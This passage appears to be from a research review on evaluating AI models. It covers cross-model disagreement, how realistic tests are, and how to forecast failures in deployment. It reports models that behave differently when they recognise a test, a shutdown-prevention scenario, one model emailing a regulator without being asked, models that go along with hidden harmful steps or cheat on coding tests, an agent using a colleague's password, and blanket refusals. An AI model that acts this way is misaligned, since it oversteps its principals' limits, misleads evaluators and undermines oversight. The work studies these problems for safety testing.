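They argue that when five different answers all fail, the specification is probably at fault, since at least one of them should have been acceptable. But failures of every kind became more common as disagreement rose. Among requests on which at least one model failed, the share on which all five failed rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find requests that models fail on, but these figures are weaker evidence that it finds contradictions in the specification.

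The individual cases are more convincing. The specification requires models to assume that users have good intentions and to withhold dangerous information, so for some research questions any answer breaks one of the rules. Even so, each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the rules differently.

Disagreement also misses problems that all the models share. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because the specification says no topic is off limits.

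### Disagreement without uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues relate their method to query by committee, where the committee is drawn from rules that fit the same labels. But four companies trained these twelve models on different data and with different aims, so when two models disagree, each may be behaving as its developer intended.

Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often differed on biology, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus. The filter blocked, for example, a request for a synthetic biology study plan. This disagreement did not come from the models' training, so more examples of good answers would not have removed it. The five OpenAI models are closer to a true committee because they share a specification.

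Disagreement between companies' models can still reveal errors when a question has a right answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, ask several models the same question more than once and compare the meanings of their answers. They estimate a model's epistemic uncertainty as

$$U=\text{similarity among its own answers}-\text{similarity to other models' answers}$$

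with both similarities averaged over pairs of answers. If a model's own answers have a similarity of 0.9 but resemble the others' answers only at 0.4, *U* is 0.5. The model is consistent, but the other models give different answers.

They tested five models of similar size from different developers on ten tasks. Among the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least, wrong answers had a significantly higher *U* than correct ones. *U* can therefore detect confident errors that asking one model repeatedly would miss. For GPT-4o on short factual questions, adding *U* to the variation among its own answers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.59 to 0.70.

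The measure worked best when correct answers closely resembled one another, as in translation. It worked poorly for summaries, because models can write different summaries that are equally good. Requests that set values against each other are more like summaries than like factual questions, so disagreement about them doesn't show that any model is uncertain. A developer could clarify the specification, retrain the models and see whether the disagreement shrinks, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

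### Telling tests from real use

A prompt designed to divide models may look like a test. Anthropic warns that a model which recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would in real use, and so appear safer than it is.

People's ratings are one measure of realism. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), five people rated each of 100 test scenarios, and the average for overall realism was 4.10 out of 5. Unusual scenarios scored lower on plausibility. But a model can distinguish a scenario from real use even when people find it plausible. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, classified most of the prompts in several collections of deception tests as test-like.

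Asking a language model to rate realism directly is unreliable. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that ratings from 0 to 10 clustered around a few values, and that the judge model sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests. They preferred to show the judge one test and one real conversation and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of these comparisons that the test wins. It would be about 50% if tests and real conversations were indistinguishable.

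They applied this to Petri, an automated testing tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the files and tool results that the tested model sees. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code raised the win rate for coding tests from 4.6% to 32.8%. In another scenario, where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%. A companion post, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, similarly reports that making individual messages in a conversation more realistic did not make the whole test convincing, because its storyline and harmful subject revealed that it was a test.

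The judge rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions, so a search that maximised its ratings would avoid some requests that people really make, including those most important for safety testing. The win rate also depends on the real conversations used for comparison, and Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 in each set.

### What more realistic prompts elicit

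The search can also optimise realism. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Petri's auditor write four candidates for each of its turns. A copy of the tested model criticised each candidate twice, the auditor revised it, and the copy then chose the version that looked most like real use.

| Tested model | Win rate before | Win rate after |
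|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The tests were still easy to recognise. Part of the improvement may also reflect the tested model's own preferences, because copies of it both selected the prompts and judged the result. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not check the win rates against human judgements. Making the tests more realistic also made them less faithful to their purpose, much as a large λ does. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the tests followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

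GPT-5.5 acted less drastically in the more realistic tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed more concerning behaviour. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when a test combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no person it could contact. The realistic versions never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take harmful steps in the original tests, where the harm was obvious, but often went along with them in the realistic tests, where they were hidden in routine work.

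An artificial prompt can elicit behaviour that rarely occurs in deployment, even if the model doesn't recognise the test, because the prompt combines conditions that seldom occur together. Greater realism does not always change a model's behaviour, though. In Kissane and colleagues' coding tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often after the tests became more realistic.

### Tests built from real conversations

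Another approach is to keep the start of a real conversation and change the rest. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. In one scenario, the model's password fails and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. The continued sessions had a win rate of 42%, against 43% for the original sessions and 29% for tests written from scratch. Some of the similarity between continued and original sessions was inevitable because each continued session kept its real opening.

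Even when a scenario opens realistically, the rest of it may be uncommon. The unwanted behaviour occurred in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the scenario and the model. These figures don't measure how often the situation itself arises.

OpenAI estimates how often failures occur in deployment by sampling real conversations without choosing the difficult ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues keep each conversation up to a user's message and have a new model write the next reply. They compared their forecasts for several GPT-5 models with what happened after release. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while tests built from prompts that had caused earlier failures did so in 7. Models also appeared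 to recognise that they were being tested about as often in the simulated conversations as in real use.

The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each failure would remain as common as before. The largest error involved a model using web search as a calculator, which was forecast to happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but happened in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, and less to changes in what users asked.

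Older conversations can still help estimate how often models fail in ordinary chat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, to estimate failure rates for recent OpenAI models. The estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for six types of failure linked to agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other types. WildChat contains few such tasks because people seldom used chatbots that way when it was collected.

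Sampling real conversations also misses rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 100,000, so Williams and colleagues still recommend deliberately difficult tests for rare, serious failures.
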